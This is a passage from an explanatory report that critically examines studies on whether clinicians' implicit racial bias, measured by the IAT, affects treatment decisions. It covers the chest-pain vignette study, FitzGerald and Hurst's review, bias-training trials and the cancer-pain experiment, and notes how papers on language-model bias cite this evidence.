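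FitzGerald and Hurst call this the "assumption method" when researchers use it to study implicit bias. The experiment doesn't measure whether a decision was implicit. Researchers assume that most clinicians intend to ignore race, and infer that any difference must come partly from something unintended. But a doctor who openly distrusts Black patients would produce the same result, as would one who believes that Black people have thicker skin or one who reasons from group averages. The experiment can show that clinicians treated the patients differently because of race, which would matter even if the cause were explicit.

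A well-designed vignette study does more than change the patient's name. In *The use of experimental vignette studies to identify drivers of variations*, Sheringham, Kuhn and Burt (2021) rated 21 such studies and judged ten to be of good quality. Their criteria included believable cases, realistic working conditions, a concealed purpose and several portrayals of each identity. If one man and one woman play all the patients, clinicians may be responding to those two people rather than to their sex.

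Showing each clinician several patients reveals whether that clinician treats them differently, but it also makes the study's purpose easier to guess. In *Initial evaluation of an intervention to address provider implicit bias*, Mulchan, Theriault and colleagues (2025) showed 36 clinicians four one-minute animations of teenage boys in pain and told them that the study was about clinical decision-making. The same survey included two Implicit Association Tests on race, which may have revealed the purpose. Two of the boys were Black and had sickle cell disease, while the other two, one Black and one White, had leukaemia. Black and White patients with the same illness can therefore be compared only through the two boys with leukaemia.

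### The chest-pain experiment

The best-known vignette experiment in this field had the same weakness on a larger scale. For *The Effect of Race and Sex on Physicians’ Recommendations for Cardiac Catheterization*, Schulman, Berlin and colleagues (1999) filmed eight actors, one for each combination of race, sex and age (55 or 70). The actors wore identical gowns, read the same scripts and made the same hand movements. The researchers also varied the type of chest pain, the level of risk and the result of a heart stress test, which gave 144 versions of the case. Each of the 720 physicians saw one version, chosen at random.

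The physicians referred 90.6% of White patients and 84.7% of Black patients for catheterisation. The odds of referral were therefore about 9.6 for White patients and 5.5 for Black patients, which gives the odds ratio of about 0.6 that the press misread as a 40% gap. Dividing the percentages gives 0.93, so Black patients were about 7% less likely to be referred. Odds ratios exaggerate the difference in likelihood most when an outcome is common, as referral was here.

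The figures for men and women were also 90.6% and 84.7%, and that coincidence is a clue to what happened. Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch, whose critique Dartmouth Medical School's *Dartmouth Researchers Urge Caution in Communicating Results to Public* (1999) summarises, split the patients by race and sex together. With 180 physicians per group, the published percentages work out as follows:

| Patient | Referrals | Rate |
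|---|---|---|
| White men | 163 of 180 | 90.6% |
| Black men | 163 of 180 | 90.6% |
| White women | 163 of 180 | 90.6% |
| Black women | 142 of 180 | 78.9% |

The whole effect comes from 21 fewer referrals for Black women. Because Black women made up half of the women and half of the Black patients, this shortfall lowered the averages for both groups equally and looked like two separate biases. The original paper reported that only Black women differed significantly from White men, but concluded that race and sex each had an independent influence. Its test for an interaction, in which one factor's effect depends on another, gave a p value of 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

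The 70-year-old Black actress accounted for most of the result and the 55-year-old Black actress for less, according to the journal's editors, whom Justman quotes. *The Health Disparities Myth*, a book that disputes the importance of biased doctors, attributes this to unconvincing acting, but this is a guess. The physicians rated the Black women as the friendliest and happiest of the four groups, which could reflect the performances or the physicians' perceptions. Adjusting for these ratings did not change the main result, but it could not remove differences that the questionnaire missed. Recruiting more physicians would not have solved the problem, because they would have watched the same two women.

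Other results also fit poorly with a general bias against Black patients. Physicians recommended a stress test for 97.8% of Black patients and 93.3% of White patients, and thought Black patients less likely to exaggerate their symptoms. Schulman and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell what form any bias took. Citing Devine, they assumed, as the assumption method does, that it was more likely to be subconscious bias than overt prejudice.

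Schwartz and colleagues also objected that the study treated catheterisation as the best care, when more treatment is not always better. Still, a 12-point gap for patients with identical symptoms would be serious if it held up with other actresses. The president of the Association of Black Cardiologists said at the time that the difference mattered however people described it, according to California Healthline's *MINORITY HEALTH*.

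### Vignettes, standardized patients and medical records

A standardized patient is an actor trained to present the same case to different clinicians, often without telling them the visit is a test. This method is more realistic than a vignette and more controlled than a study of real patients.

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Vignette | Whether identity changes what clinicians say they would do | Whether they would do it in practice, and why |
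| Standardized patient | Whether clinicians question, examine or treat one actor differently from another | Whether identity or the individual actor made the difference, and why |
| Medical records | Whether real groups received different treatment, and how different | Whether identity caused the difference |

Vignettes are cheap enough to test many clinicians on many combinations of patient characteristics. Their obvious weakness is that clinicians are not prescribing for real patients. Sheringham and colleagues cite studies in which vignette answers matched clinicians' stated intentions and behaviour better than medical records did, partly because doctors do not write down everything they do. This is more reassuring about ordinary clinical choices than about bias, since a doctor who suspects a test has more reason to hide unequal treatment than to hide which drug they prefer.

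Standardized patients can reveal differences in conversation, such as which questions a doctor asks, that a fixed case cannot. But they cost more, so studies tend to use few of them, which brings back the problem of the two actresses. They also work better for complaints an actor can describe convincingly, such as back pain, than for injuries that show on an X-ray, such as a broken arm.

Medical records cover real decisions about millions of patients, but they often omit the reason for a decision. *The Health Disparities Myth* describes a nurse practitioner near Washington, D.C., who asked her patients, many of them young Black women, whether they had had a recent Pap smear, a test for cervical cancer. Many had been swabbed for a sexually transmitted infection and thought that was a Pap smear, so they said yes and she did not perform one. Her records would have suggested that she was neglecting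 Black patients. Clinical details missing from the records can also differ by race. The book notes that heart scans more often show that Black patients' arteries are unsuitable for some procedures.

Researchers can learn more from records by comparing doctors. The book cites Chen and colleagues, who studied about 40,000 Medicare patients with heart attacks. Among White doctors' patients, 45.7% of White patients and 38.4% of Black patients had catheterisation. Among Black doctors' patients, the figures were 49.6% and 38.2%. The book treats these results as strong evidence against racial bias. They are evidence against simple hostility by White doctors, but we can learn little from them about implicit bias, because Black doctors grow up with the same cultural stereotypes and could hold the same associations.

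None of these three methods measures implicit associations. To connect those associations with decisions, researchers have to have the same clinicians take an IAT and make decisions about a set of patients, then test for an interaction, that is, whether the gap in decisions between Black and White patients widens as the clinician's D score rises.

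## What FitzGerald, Hurst and their colleagues found

Few studies have both given clinicians an IAT and recorded how they treat patients. The 2017 review by FitzGerald and Hurst, two ethics researchers at the University of Geneva, covers those published up to early 2013. Several papers on bias in language models cite the review as evidence of how clinicians behave.

### The search and the count

The two reviewers asked whether trained health professionals show implicit biases towards certain types of patient. They searched four databases for peer-reviewed articles published between March 2003 and March 2013 and found 3,767 titles. They narrowed these to 28 articles, read them in full and kept 27. They found another 15 in the reference lists of those articles, for a total of 42.

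Seventeen of the 42 articles used an implicit measure: 15 used the IAT and two used subliminal priming. The other 25 were vignette experiments, which can show unequal treatment but not whether its cause is implicit. Twenty-seven articles dealt with race or ethnicity and 14 with gender. The reviewers included every type of bias partly because the American focus on Black and White patients does not suit every country. They cite a Swiss experiment in which doctors in the German-speaking region made less favourable treatment decisions for fictional Serbian patients, but the difference for fictional Ghanaian patients was not significant.

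FitzGerald and Hurst report that 35 of the 42 articles found evidence of implicit bias. Not all 35 showed that clinicians treated patients unequally. Fifteen used implicit measures, and some of those recorded only test scores. One gave a race IAT to 2,535 doctors through a public website.

The other 20 were vignette studies, which counted if the patient's identity affected almost any response, including the diagnosis, the treatment, and the number of questions or tests. Barnhart and colleagues (2006) found that race and gender did not significantly affect which treatments 544 physicians preferred. Their study is still among the 35, presumably because the physicians did respond to social circumstances, such as whether the patient had a demanding career.

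A simple count also doesn't account for how many comparisons each study made. Fourteen of the vignette studies examined several patient characteristics. A study that tests four characteristics against five outcomes makes 20 comparisons. If none of the characteristics had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the study would still have about a 64% chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% threshold. The review also gives no estimate of how large the bias is, because the reviewers counted studies instead of pooling their results.

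The largest study in the review found no racial bias in opioid prescribing in emergency medicine, where the prescribing gap is best documented. Tamayo-Sarver and colleagues (2003) gave vignettes to 2,872 emergency physicians. The patient's race or ethnicity had no effect on opioid prescribing, although mentioning socially desirable facts about the patient raised it by 4% for migraine and 6% for back pain. FitzGerald and Hurst suspect that the physicians guessed the study's purpose, because each read about three patients of different ethnicities. That could have hidden a bias, but participants in four other vignette studies were told the purpose and still showed bias.

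### Two odd results

Burgess and colleagues (2008) asked 382 general internists how they would treat a patient with chronic low back pain. Race alone made no significant difference. The researchers also made some patients "challenging", for example by having them act belligerently and ask for a specific opioid. Physicians were more likely to offer a higher dose or a stronger opioid to a challenging Black patient than to one who was not challenging. With White patients, the same behaviour made physicians slightly less likely to do so. The researchers had expected challenging behaviour to count against Black patients.

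FitzGerald and Hurst suggest that a racial stereotype may explain this. That is possible, but a stereotype could have explained the expected result just as easily, which is the problem Justman identified with theories of unconscious bias. The physicians might also have taken a Black patient's insistence as a sign of severe pain, or wanted to end an argument. It isn't clear which patients received worse care, since a stronger opioid is not necessarily better treatment.

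The other odd result comes from Dehlendorf and colleagues (2010), who asked 524 health care providers about contraception for fictional patients who differed in race and social class. The providers were more likely to recommend intrauterine contraception to Black and Latina women than to White women when the patients were poorer, but race made no difference when they were better off.

The reviewers treat this as bias against poorer Latina patients, although the providers recommended an effective treatment to them more often. That is good care if the providers were responding to what the women needed, but not if they were acting on a view about who should have children. A study that averaged over social class could have missed the pattern.

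### The evidence on treatment

The review covers fewer independent studies than articles, as FitzGerald and Hurst acknowledge. Eight vignette articles appear to use data from one experiment in the United States, Britain and Germany, and two IAT articles appear to use the same 86 paediatricians. Counting each data set once leaves 34 studies, of which 27 found bias. This lowers the share only slightly, from 83% to 79%, but the overlap matters much more among the few studies that compare IAT scores with what clinicians do.

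The review lists nine studies of that kind:

- Three compared IAT scores with how patients experienced real visits. Two are the studies by Cooper and Penner. In the third, Blair and colleagues (2013) studied 134 clinicians and found that Black patients rated those with more implicit bias lower on patient-centred care.
- Four compared IAT scores with responses to vignettes.
- One asked whether prejudice against people who inject drugs helped explain why stressed nurses wanted to change jobs.
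- One is the website survey of 2,535 doctors, for which the review's own table gives only IAT scores.

FitzGerald and Hurst describe the four vignette studies as linking pro-White bias to treatment that favoured White patients. However, one of the four is about mental illness, not race, and two drew on the same 86 paediatricians. The review's evidence on race and treatment decisions therefore comes from two groups of doctors, 373 in all.

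The abstract nevertheless reports that every study looking for a correlation found worse care where implicit bias was higher. The reviewers are far more cautious in the discussion. They mention a study of medical students that found no significant association between implicit bias and clinical assessments, which they had left out because their review excluded students. They cite three more null results from after their search ended. They also report that researchers agree there is a "lack of good evidence for a direct negative influence of biases" on clinical decisions.

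Both statements can be true, because the abstract describes the studies that met the criteria and the discussion describes the wider field. But anyone who reads only the abstract will get a stronger claim than the reviewers defend. The reviewers also warn that journals may have published too few null results, and that few of the studies measured real treatment outcomes.

FitzGerald and Hurst consider the evidence clearer for conversations between clinicians and patients. They infer that worse conversations probably lead to worse treatment. This is plausible, but the three studies of real visits measured communication and patients' reactions, not prescribing.

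### The doctor who does not prescribe

In the review's background section, FitzGerald and Hurst describe, as an illustration, a doctor who perceives a Black patient as less competent and so does not prescribe a medication. They cite no study for this example, and their table describes no study that measured how competent doctors thought a Black patient was and then whether they prescribed.

*Implicit Bias in LLMs* (Lin and Li, 2025), a survey of research on language models, repeats the example and cites the review for it. Lin and Li write that a physician "may" refrain from prescribing, but they present this as an instance of disparities in medical decisions, so a reader could reasonably assume that someone had observed it. They also describe the physician as *consciously* associating Black patients with lower competence, which would make the bias explicit.

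Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) make a more serious error in *Echoes of Biases*, a study of how stigmatising words in hospital notes affect an AI model. They cite the review as evidence that racial bias extends to intensive care. The review does include an intensive care experiment, by Barnato and colleagues (2011), in which 33 hospital physicians treated actors playing critically ill patients. Their treatment decisions did not differ between Black and White patients, even though they believed that Black patients were more likely to want life-sustaining treatment. FitzGerald and Hurst point out that the physicians may have been on their best behaviour, but the experiment is still not evidence of bias in treatment.

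Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, cite the review more safely, for the statement that implicit bias in clinicians is well documented. That is fair if it means that clinicians show these associations on tests, but too strong if it means that the associations are known to change treatment.

Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues (2024), in *AgentClinic*, draw on the review to define implicit bias, then simulate it by instructing language models to play biased doctors and patients. One instruction tells the simulated patient to distrust the doctor because of the doctor's sexual orientation. The instruction states this attitude outright, so the bias is explicit, despite being labelled implicit.

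These citations matter to the claim that a model has *inherited* a habit from doctors, because that claim requires evidence that doctors have the habit. They do not affect what the researchers measured in their models.

### Whether training reduces implicit bias

If implicit associations worsen care, weakening them should improve it. FitzGerald, Martin and colleagues (2019), in *Interventions designed to reduce implicit prejudices and implicit stereotypes*, looked for methods that would be practical in workplaces. They found 30 articles from 2005 to 2015 that used the IAT or a similar measure to test 47 interventions on adults. Eighteen came from one article about a competition between researchers.

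| Type of intervention | Tested | Effective at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Imagining another group's perspective, learning about it or imagining contact with it | 11 | 4 |
| Seeing or imagining people who contradict the stereotype | 8 | 7 |
| Appealing to egalitarian values | 8 | 4 |
| Identifying oneself with the other group | 7 | 6 |
| Practising new associations | 5 | 5 |
| Inducing an emotion or mood | 4 | 3 |
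| Deliberately overriding the bias | 3 | 3 |
| Taking a drug | 1 | 1 |

Thirty-three of the 47 interventions worked at least once, but only in the sense that people scored lower on the test, usually straight afterwards and at most a month later. One of the three successful ways of overriding bias was teaching people to fake the IAT, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean a weaker association. Several other interventions succeeded only after researchers changed a version that had failed. Two studies gave participants a Black avatar, and implicit bias fell in one and rose in the other.

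None of the studies was long-term. When the competition's organisers later retested successful interventions after delays of hours or days, none still had an effect. FitzGerald and colleagues think this is partly to be expected, because people go back to the culture that gave them the associations. They conclude that the short, one-off sessions institutions most want may not exist in a form that works. They suggest alternatives that don't require changing anyone's associations, such as monitoring for unequal outcomes and leaving less to individual discretion.

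Other summaries of this research broadly agree. According to *A Brief Online Implicit Bias Intervention for School Mental Health Clinicians*, a meta-analysis of nearly 500 studies found small to moderate changes in implicit bias, mostly from one-off laboratory procedures with temporary effects. *Eliminating Explicit and Implicit Biases in Health Care* identifies one exception, a programme for undergraduates that combined several techniques and had effects lasting eight weeks, but nobody had reproduced the result. The same article reverses the 2019 review's finding that imagining people who contradict a stereotype worked better than perspective-taking.

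Many of these experiments used psychology students. In *The nature and validity of implicit bias training for health care providers*, Hagiwara, Duffy and colleagues (2024) instead reviewed 77 studies of training in health care, published between 2003 and 2022. About half of the training was mainly about race or ethnicity, and two-thirds did not specify whether it addressed implicit prejudice or implicit stereotypes.

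The distinction between implicit prejudice and implicit stereotypes matters because training may reduce one without changing the other. One intervention in the 2019 review reduced implicit prejudice against Black people but not the stereotype that links Black people with physical ability and White people with mental ability.

The 2024 review found no measurable change in the behaviour of people who had attended training, according to Medical Xpress' *Meta-study results suggest most implicit bias training for health care providers has flawed methodology*. This does not prove that training is useless, since a poorly designed study can miss a real effect.

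Clinicians often believe that training helps. Sabin and colleagues contacted 119 clinicians a year after they took a 35- to 40-minute online course on implicit bias. Of the 56 who replied, 42 said it had affected their teaching or practice, and 23 said it had affected their clinical practice specifically. Those 23 are only 19% of the original group, and people who found the course useful may have been more likely to reply. The study also had no comparison group, and the follow-up ran from December 2020 to March 2021, when the pandemic and the movement for social justice gave clinicians other reasons to think about bias.

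Mulchan and colleagues ran a more demanding test, randomly assigning clinicians who treat children with sickle cell disease to one of two sessions. Thirty-six clinicians completed the study. Seventeen attended a 90-minute live session on seeing patients as individuals and taking their perspective, and the other 19 watched an hour-long recording about treating sickle cell pain.

Three months later, the average D score on the adult-face IAT had risen from 0.45 to 0.49 in the trained group and fallen from 0.45 to 0.37 in the comparison group. Neither that difference nor any change in the clinicians' treatment ratings was statistically significant, though with groups this small, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. In focus groups, participants called the training relevant and asked for more time to practise the techniques.

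Before the training, 81% of the clinicians showed at least a slight preference for White people on the adult-face IAT. But their treatment ratings over the whole study did not differ significantly by the patient's race, so the training had no clear racial gap to close. A trial that weakened clinicians' associations and thereby narrowed a gap in treatment would be much better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation between IAT scores and prescriptions.

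## Whether clinicians with stronger implicit bias prescribe differently

Most studies that compare clinicians' IAT scores with their treatment decisions find no link. Fiscella, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Is physician implicit bias associated with differences in care by patient race*, report the most important exception for prescribing. They sent Black and White actors with the same story of cancer pain to doctors who did not know which of their patients were actors. Doctors with higher IAT scores favoured White patients more when prescribing opioids. But the experiment was small, and its estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be anywhere from modest to very large.

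### Why the test is an interaction

If implicit bias affects prescribing, the gap between White and Black patients should widen as doctors' IAT scores rise. It is not enough to find that doctors with high scores prescribe fewer opioids, since they might prescribe fewer to everyone. Researchers usually test for this interaction between score and race with an equation like this one:

log odds of a prescription = a + (b × Black) + (c × IAT) + (d × Black × IAT)

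"Black" is 1 for a Black patient and 0 for a White patient, so the terms containing b and d are zero for White patients. Each extra IAT point therefore changes the log odds by c for White patients and by c + d for Black patients. The interaction, d, is the difference between these two slopes. If d is zero, the racial gap in log odds is the same whatever the doctor's IAT score, so the score doesn't help explain the gap. Researchers usually report the results as odds ratios, which turn these additions into multiplications.

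Even a clear interaction does not show which doctors treat patients unequally. Suppose doctors prescribe an opioid to these percentages of patients:

| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Situation A, low-scoring doctors | 60% | 60% |
| Situation A, high-scoring doctors | 70% | 50% |
| Situation B, low-scoring doctors | 50% | 70% |
| Situation B, high-scoring doctors | 60% | 60% |

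The interaction is the same in both situations. In A, high-scoring doctors favour White patients. In B, high-scoring doctors treat both groups alike and low-scoring doctors favour Black patients.

Researchers can randomly assign doctors a Black or White patient but not an IAT score, and doctors with high scores may also differ in age, training or type of practice. An interaction between patient race and IAT score therefore shows that the treatment gap varies with the score, but it does not establish that implicit bias causes the gap.

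Detecting an interaction also takes many more doctors than detecting a simple correlation, because researchers must compare two slopes, each estimated from half the sample. Suppose IAT scores correlated at 0.10 with prescribing for White patients and not at all with prescribing for Black patients. If each doctor saw one patient, a study would need about 3,100 doctors for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The largest such study described below had 543 doctors.

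### Decisions about written cases

Green, Carney and colleagues (2007) reported the first interaction of this kind in *Implicit Bias Among Physicians and Its Prediction of Thrombolysis Decisions*. They emailed residents in internal and emergency medicine at four academic medical centres in Atlanta and Boston. The 287 residents in the study read about a patient whose heart was suddenly short of blood, and decided whether to recommend thrombolysis, a treatment that dissolves clots. The patient was Black in half the versions and White in the other half. The residents then took three IATs.

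The residents' average score on the prejudice test was 0.36. Those with higher scores were more likely to recommend thrombolysis for the White patient and less likely to recommend it for the Black patient (p = 0.009). The other two tests measured stereotypes about how cooperative patients are. *Implicit Racial/Ethnic Bias Among Health Care Professionals* (Hall, Chapman and colleagues, 2015), a review of 15 studies, lists coefficients for both stereotype tests, and neither test significantly predicted treatment. This is some evidence against the idea that doctors withhold treatment because they expect Black patients not to cooperate.

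Dawson and Arkes objected to how the researchers had interpreted the interaction, and wanted to look at what doctors with particular scores did. In *Response to Dawson and Arkes*, Green, Carney and Banaji (2009) refused to read the results that way. They argued that a graph of an interaction also contains the average effects of race and IAT score, so single points on it can mislead, and said they had made no causal claim. Their account of what an interaction means statistically is defensible, but it leaves open whether the residents were in situation A or situation B. Without looking at particular scores, nobody can say that the high-scoring residents treated Black patients worse than White ones.

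Sabin, Rivara and Greenwald (2008), in *Physician Implicit Attitudes and Stereotypes About Race and Quality of Medical Care*, looked for a similar pattern among 95 paediatricians at one university and did not find it. Each doctor read four deliberately ambiguous cases, about pain after surgery, a urinary tract infection, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and asthma. Two of the patients were Black and two were White. None of the three IATs was significantly related to racial differences in treatment. The only significant racial difference was for the urinary tract infection, where doctors recommended the ideal option, treatment at home, for 71% of Black patients and 55% of White patients.

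Sabin and Greenwald (2012), in *The influence of implicit bias on treatment recommendations*, later analysed each condition in the same survey separately for 86 of the paediatricians. They found an association only for pain. Paediatricians with stronger pro-White scores were less likely to agree with giving a Black patient an opioid after surgery (correlation −0.38).

That correlation is about prescribing, but it is fragile. The analysis produced 24 correlations, from three IATs, four conditions and two races. Three were significant, and chance alone would produce about one. Only about half the doctors took the prejudice test, and only about half of those read the pain case with a Black patient, so the result depends on roughly 20 to 30 people. As Justman points out, pro-White scores in the same analysis also correlated with recommending ibuprofen, the weaker option, for the *White* patient.

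In the largest study with a written case, doctors' IAT scores did not predict any racial difference in their treatment recommendations. Oliver, Wells and colleagues (2014), in *Do Physicians' Implicit Views of African Americans Affect Clinical Decision Making?*, asked 543 family doctors and internists whether they would recommend a knee replacement for a 55-year-old man with severe knee arthritis. A small photograph showed either a Black or a White man.

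According to the abstract, the doctors recommended surgery to 47% of Black patients and 38% of White patients (p = 0.439). The percentages and the p value are inconsistent, because a nine-point gap among about 470 answers would be close to statistical significance. Either way, there was no sign that doctors recommended surgery more often for White patients.

This null result is more informative about stereotypes than about prejudice. To save time, the researchers gave the 464 doctors recruited online only an IAT on medical cooperation, so they had prejudice scores for just 72 doctors. Oliver and colleagues chose the cooperation test because they understood that Green's team had found a stronger effect with it, but the coefficients in Hall and colleagues' review show a weaker one. The largest attempt to reproduce the 2007 finding therefore relied mainly on a different test from the one that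 produced it.

Other studies with written cases mostly agree with the null result:

- Haider and colleagues (2011), whose results Hall and colleagues summarise, tested 202 first-year medical students with an average prejudice score of 0.32. The scores did not significantly predict how they rated patients' pain or how far they trusted patients. First-year students have little clinical experience, though, and the outcomes in the review are assessments rather than prescriptions.
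- Medical News Today reported on a study of 215 surgeons and other clinicians. They showed a moderate preference for White people and a strong one for upper-class people, but neither influenced their decisions.
- Chelimsky, Simpson and colleagues, in *Does Unconscious Bias Affect How Pediatricians Manage Their Patients?*, concluded that paediatricians' racial and class biases had minimal effects on their answers.

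### Decisions about real patients

Researchers can avoid the artificiality of written cases by matching clinicians' IAT scores with their patients' medical records. Blair and colleagues (2014), whose study is also in Hall and colleagues' review, did this for 138 primary care clinicians in Denver and 4,794 of their patients with high blood pressure. Clinicians with higher scores were no less likely to step up treatment for Black patients relative to White ones (estimate 0.007, standard error 0.030). The difference for Hispanic patients was not significant either.

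However, Black patients of clinicians with higher implicit bias scores were less likely to take their medication as prescribed. This would make sense if bias worsens the conversation and the patient's trust rather than the choice of drug. But it was the only significant result among eight, and these patients' blood pressure control was not significantly worse.

Kalbaugh, Beidelman and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Racial Bias and Unintentional Harm in Vascular Care*, did find a link between IAT scores and real treatment, but it involved overtreatment rather than undertreatment. They matched the scores of 218 US vascular specialists with records of procedures on 6,588 patients with claudication, leg pain caused by narrowed arteries. Guidelines do not support treating claudication with procedures on arteries below the knee, which increase the risk of amputation. Yet 19% of the Black patients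 and 13% of the White patients had one.

Among doctors without a pro-White score, the adjusted odds of such a procedure were 1.24 times as high for Black patients as for White patients, but the difference was not significant. Among doctors with a pro-White score, the odds were about twice as high for Black patients (1.24 × 1.62). The 1.62 is the interaction, and its 95% confidence interval was 1.02 to 2.57.

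That interval only just excludes 1, and the interaction was not significant before adjustment (1.42, from 0.91 to 2.19). The analysis included only 9% of the 2,512 specialists invited. The study also reduced IAT scores to two categories, so a slight preference counted the same as a strong one. Some procedures dated from 2012, but the doctors took the test in 2021 or 2022.

Among patients of doctors with pro-White scores, Black patients had 2.34 times the odds of losing a leg or foot within a year. Among patients of doctors with no bias, the ratio was 1.29, but its confidence interval ran from 0.33 to 4.99, so the racial gap in amputations could be the same for both groups of doctors.

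In their discussion of knee surgery, Oliver and colleagues suggest one possible reason why a doctor with a negative association would operate more, rather than less. Doctors may choose surgery for patients they do not expect to manage with medication and physical therapy. Kalbaugh's team could not check whether a stereotype about cooperation was responsible, because they used only the prejudice test.

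### Unannounced patients with cancer pain

Fiscella and colleagues combined the controlled cases of a vignette experiment with real visits and real prescriptions. Between 2012 and 2016, they recruited primary care doctors and cancer specialists in New York, Indiana and Michigan. The doctors agreed to two unannounced visits from standardized patients, who were played by actors, but did not know that the patients' race would vary. The study included 90 doctors and 183 visits. When asked later, doctors had identified the actor in only 15% of cases.

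The actors played men with lung cancer that had spread to the bone. They said they had recently moved from another state and were still in pain despite taking more opioid medication than their previous doctor had prescribed. The researchers sent detailed medical records ahead of each visit. They used 17 actors, which makes it less likely that one performance produced the result, as may have happened in the chest-pain experiment. In one of the two visits, the actor asked more questions and was more assertive, but this did not reduce the effect of race on prescribing.

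Uncontrolled cancer pain is also a better test than back pain or a sprained ankle, because an opioid is clearly appropriate and prescribing none is easier to classify as worse care. Doctors prescribed no opioid in 30% of visits by Black actors and 22% of visits by White actors.

After the visits, 83 of the doctors took a version of the race IAT that included faces showing pain. The equation for prescribing gave these results:

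| Term | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Black patient, for a doctor with an IAT score of zero | 1.90 | 0.36 to 10.16 |
| One extra IAT point, White patient | 4.25 | 0.79 to 22.92 |
| Interaction | 0.113 | 0.064 to 0.783, as printed |

One extra IAT point multiplies the odds of an opioid prescription by 4.25 for a White patient and by about 0.48 (4.25 × 0.113) for a Black patient. The article's text gives slightly different figures, a 376% increase and a 47% decrease. One point is a large difference, nearly two standard deviations in this sample. An increase of one standard deviation would multiply the odds by about 2.2 for White patients and 0.7 for Black patients.

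Most of the interaction comes from White patients. High-scoring doctors were slightly less generous to Black patients than low-scoring doctors were, but much more generous to White patients. Fiscella and colleagues see this pattern as consistent with favouritism towards one's own group. An account based only on negative stereotypes of Black patients would not predict it.

The two lines cross where the odds are equal for both groups:

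1.90 × 0.113^IAT = 1, so IAT = ln(1.90) / −ln(0.113) ≈ 0.3

The equation predicts more opioids for Black patients when a doctor scores below about 0.3, and more for White patients when the score is higher. The average score was 0.89 and the standard deviation was 0.53, so if scores followed a bell curve, only about one doctor in eight would score below this crossing point, and most of the sample would be nearer to situation A. However, the crossing point depends on the estimate of 1.90, whose confidence interval runs from about a third to ten, so the true crossing point could be very different.

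The researchers had not predicted that low-scoring doctors would favour Black patients. They suggest that some doctors overcompensate to show they are not biased, but say they know of no evidence that low scorers do this more than others.

The fitted lines are also only a rough match for the raw percentages. At the average IAT score, the lines imply that Black patients' odds of getting an opioid were about a quarter of White patients' odds, while the raw percentages imply about two-thirds.

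### How much the cancer-pain result can support

The printed confidence interval for the interaction contains an error. An odds ratio should lie halfway between its two limits on a logarithmic scale, so with an estimate of 0.113 and an upper limit of 0.783, the lower limit should be about 0.016 (0.113² / 0.783), not 0.064. The lower limit is probably the misprint, because the reported p value of 0.029 fits the upper one.

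The corrected interval is even wider than the printed one, with each extra IAT point reducing the odds for Black patients relative to White patients by anywhere from about a fifth to more than 98%. The difference between the two slopes was significant, but neither slope differed significantly from zero by itself. Doctors withheld opioids at only about 47 visits, which is little information for estimating how two groups of patients fared at every level of bias.

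Multiple testing adds to the uncertainty. The researchers tested the interaction for seven outcomes, including how much doctors talked and whether they discussed the patient's prognosis. The interaction was significant for two of them, opioid prescribing and how fully doctors responded to the patient's concerns about pain. Neither result met the p value of about 0.007 that a standard correction for seven tests would require. The researchers did not apply one because their sample was small and they did not want to miss a real effect.

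No published study had validated the pain version of the IAT. Its average score of 0.89 is also far above the averages of 0.18 to 0.43 on the standard prejudice tests in the vignette studies, so a score of 0.3 may not mean the same thing on both tests. Fiscella and colleagues report similar results when they left out the faces in pain, which is somewhat reassuring.

The doctors took the test after the visits, and those who had seen Black actors scored higher (1.02 against 0.79). Random assignment should have made the two groups similar. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 20, but meeting the actors may also have affected the scores.

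Finally, each doctor saw either two Black actors or two White ones, so the experiment compares different doctors with similar scores rather than one doctor's treatment of both groups.

The closest thing to a follow-up is *Pilot investigation into the influence of racial implicit bias* (Gonzalez, Deno and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 75 early-career doctors in New York interviewed Black or White actors by video. One actor played a man whose heart problem looked like a stomach complaint, and another played a woman with broken ribs whose pain had not responded to paracetamol and ibuprofen. The researchers added interruptions and time pressure to imitate a working clinic, then scored the doctors' notes for accuracy.

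None of the correlations between IAT scores and treatment was significant. In the heart case, doctors with stronger stereotypes about cooperation tended to reason less accurately about Black patients (correlation 0.36, p = 0.075). In the broken ribs case, scores on the prejudice test had almost no correlation with how well doctors treated Black patients' pain, but doctors with higher scores tended to treat White patients' pain better. The published table lists this second correlation as 0.3, but its confidence interval of −0.60 to 0.07 shows that it should be negative. Lower treatment scores meant better treatment.

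The pain results therefore point in the same direction as those of Fiscella and colleagues, but they are very weak evidence. Each correlation came from only 25 to 33 doctors, too few to reliably detect a correlation much below 0.5. The researchers also analysed Black and White patients separately and did not test the interaction, which would show whether the correlations differed.

### Counting the results

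Hall and colleagues found ten studies up to 2014 that related implicit racial bias to a health care outcome. Of 80 associations with how patients and clinicians interacted, 33 were significant or nearly so (p < 0.10). Only 7 of 40 associations with treatment decisions met that threshold, and chance alone would produce about four such results in 40 tests.

The 40 associations also come from only a few samples. Thirty are from the two analyses of the same paediatricians, eight from Green's study and two from Blair's. All seven positive results come from Green's study and Sabin and Greenwald's re-analysis. Hall's team declined to pool the associations because so many came from the same samples.

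A later review by Maina and colleagues (2018), quoted by Justman, found four studies that linked implicit bias to patient care or outcomes and eight that found no association. Another, by Dehon and colleagues (2017), cited by Fiscella and colleagues, found a significant relationship between implicit bias and clinical decisions in two of nine vignette studies.

The main studies of treatment, including those published since these reviews, are:

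| Study | Clinicians | Patients | Did the racial gap change with IAT score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green, 2007 | 287 residents | Written case | Yes |
| Sabin, 2008 and 2012 | 95 and 86 paediatricians, from one survey | Written cases | Only for pain, in the re-analysis |
| Haider, 2011 | 202 students | Written cases | No |
| Oliver, 2014 | 543 doctors | Written case | No |
| Blair, 2014 | 138 clinicians | Real patients | Not for treatment |
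| Fiscella, 2021 | 90 doctors | Unannounced actors | Yes |
| Kalbaugh, 2025 | 218 specialists | Real patients | Yes, for harmful procedures |
| Gonzalez, 2026 | 75 doctors | Actors on video | No significant correlation |

### Whether the theory has outrun the evidence

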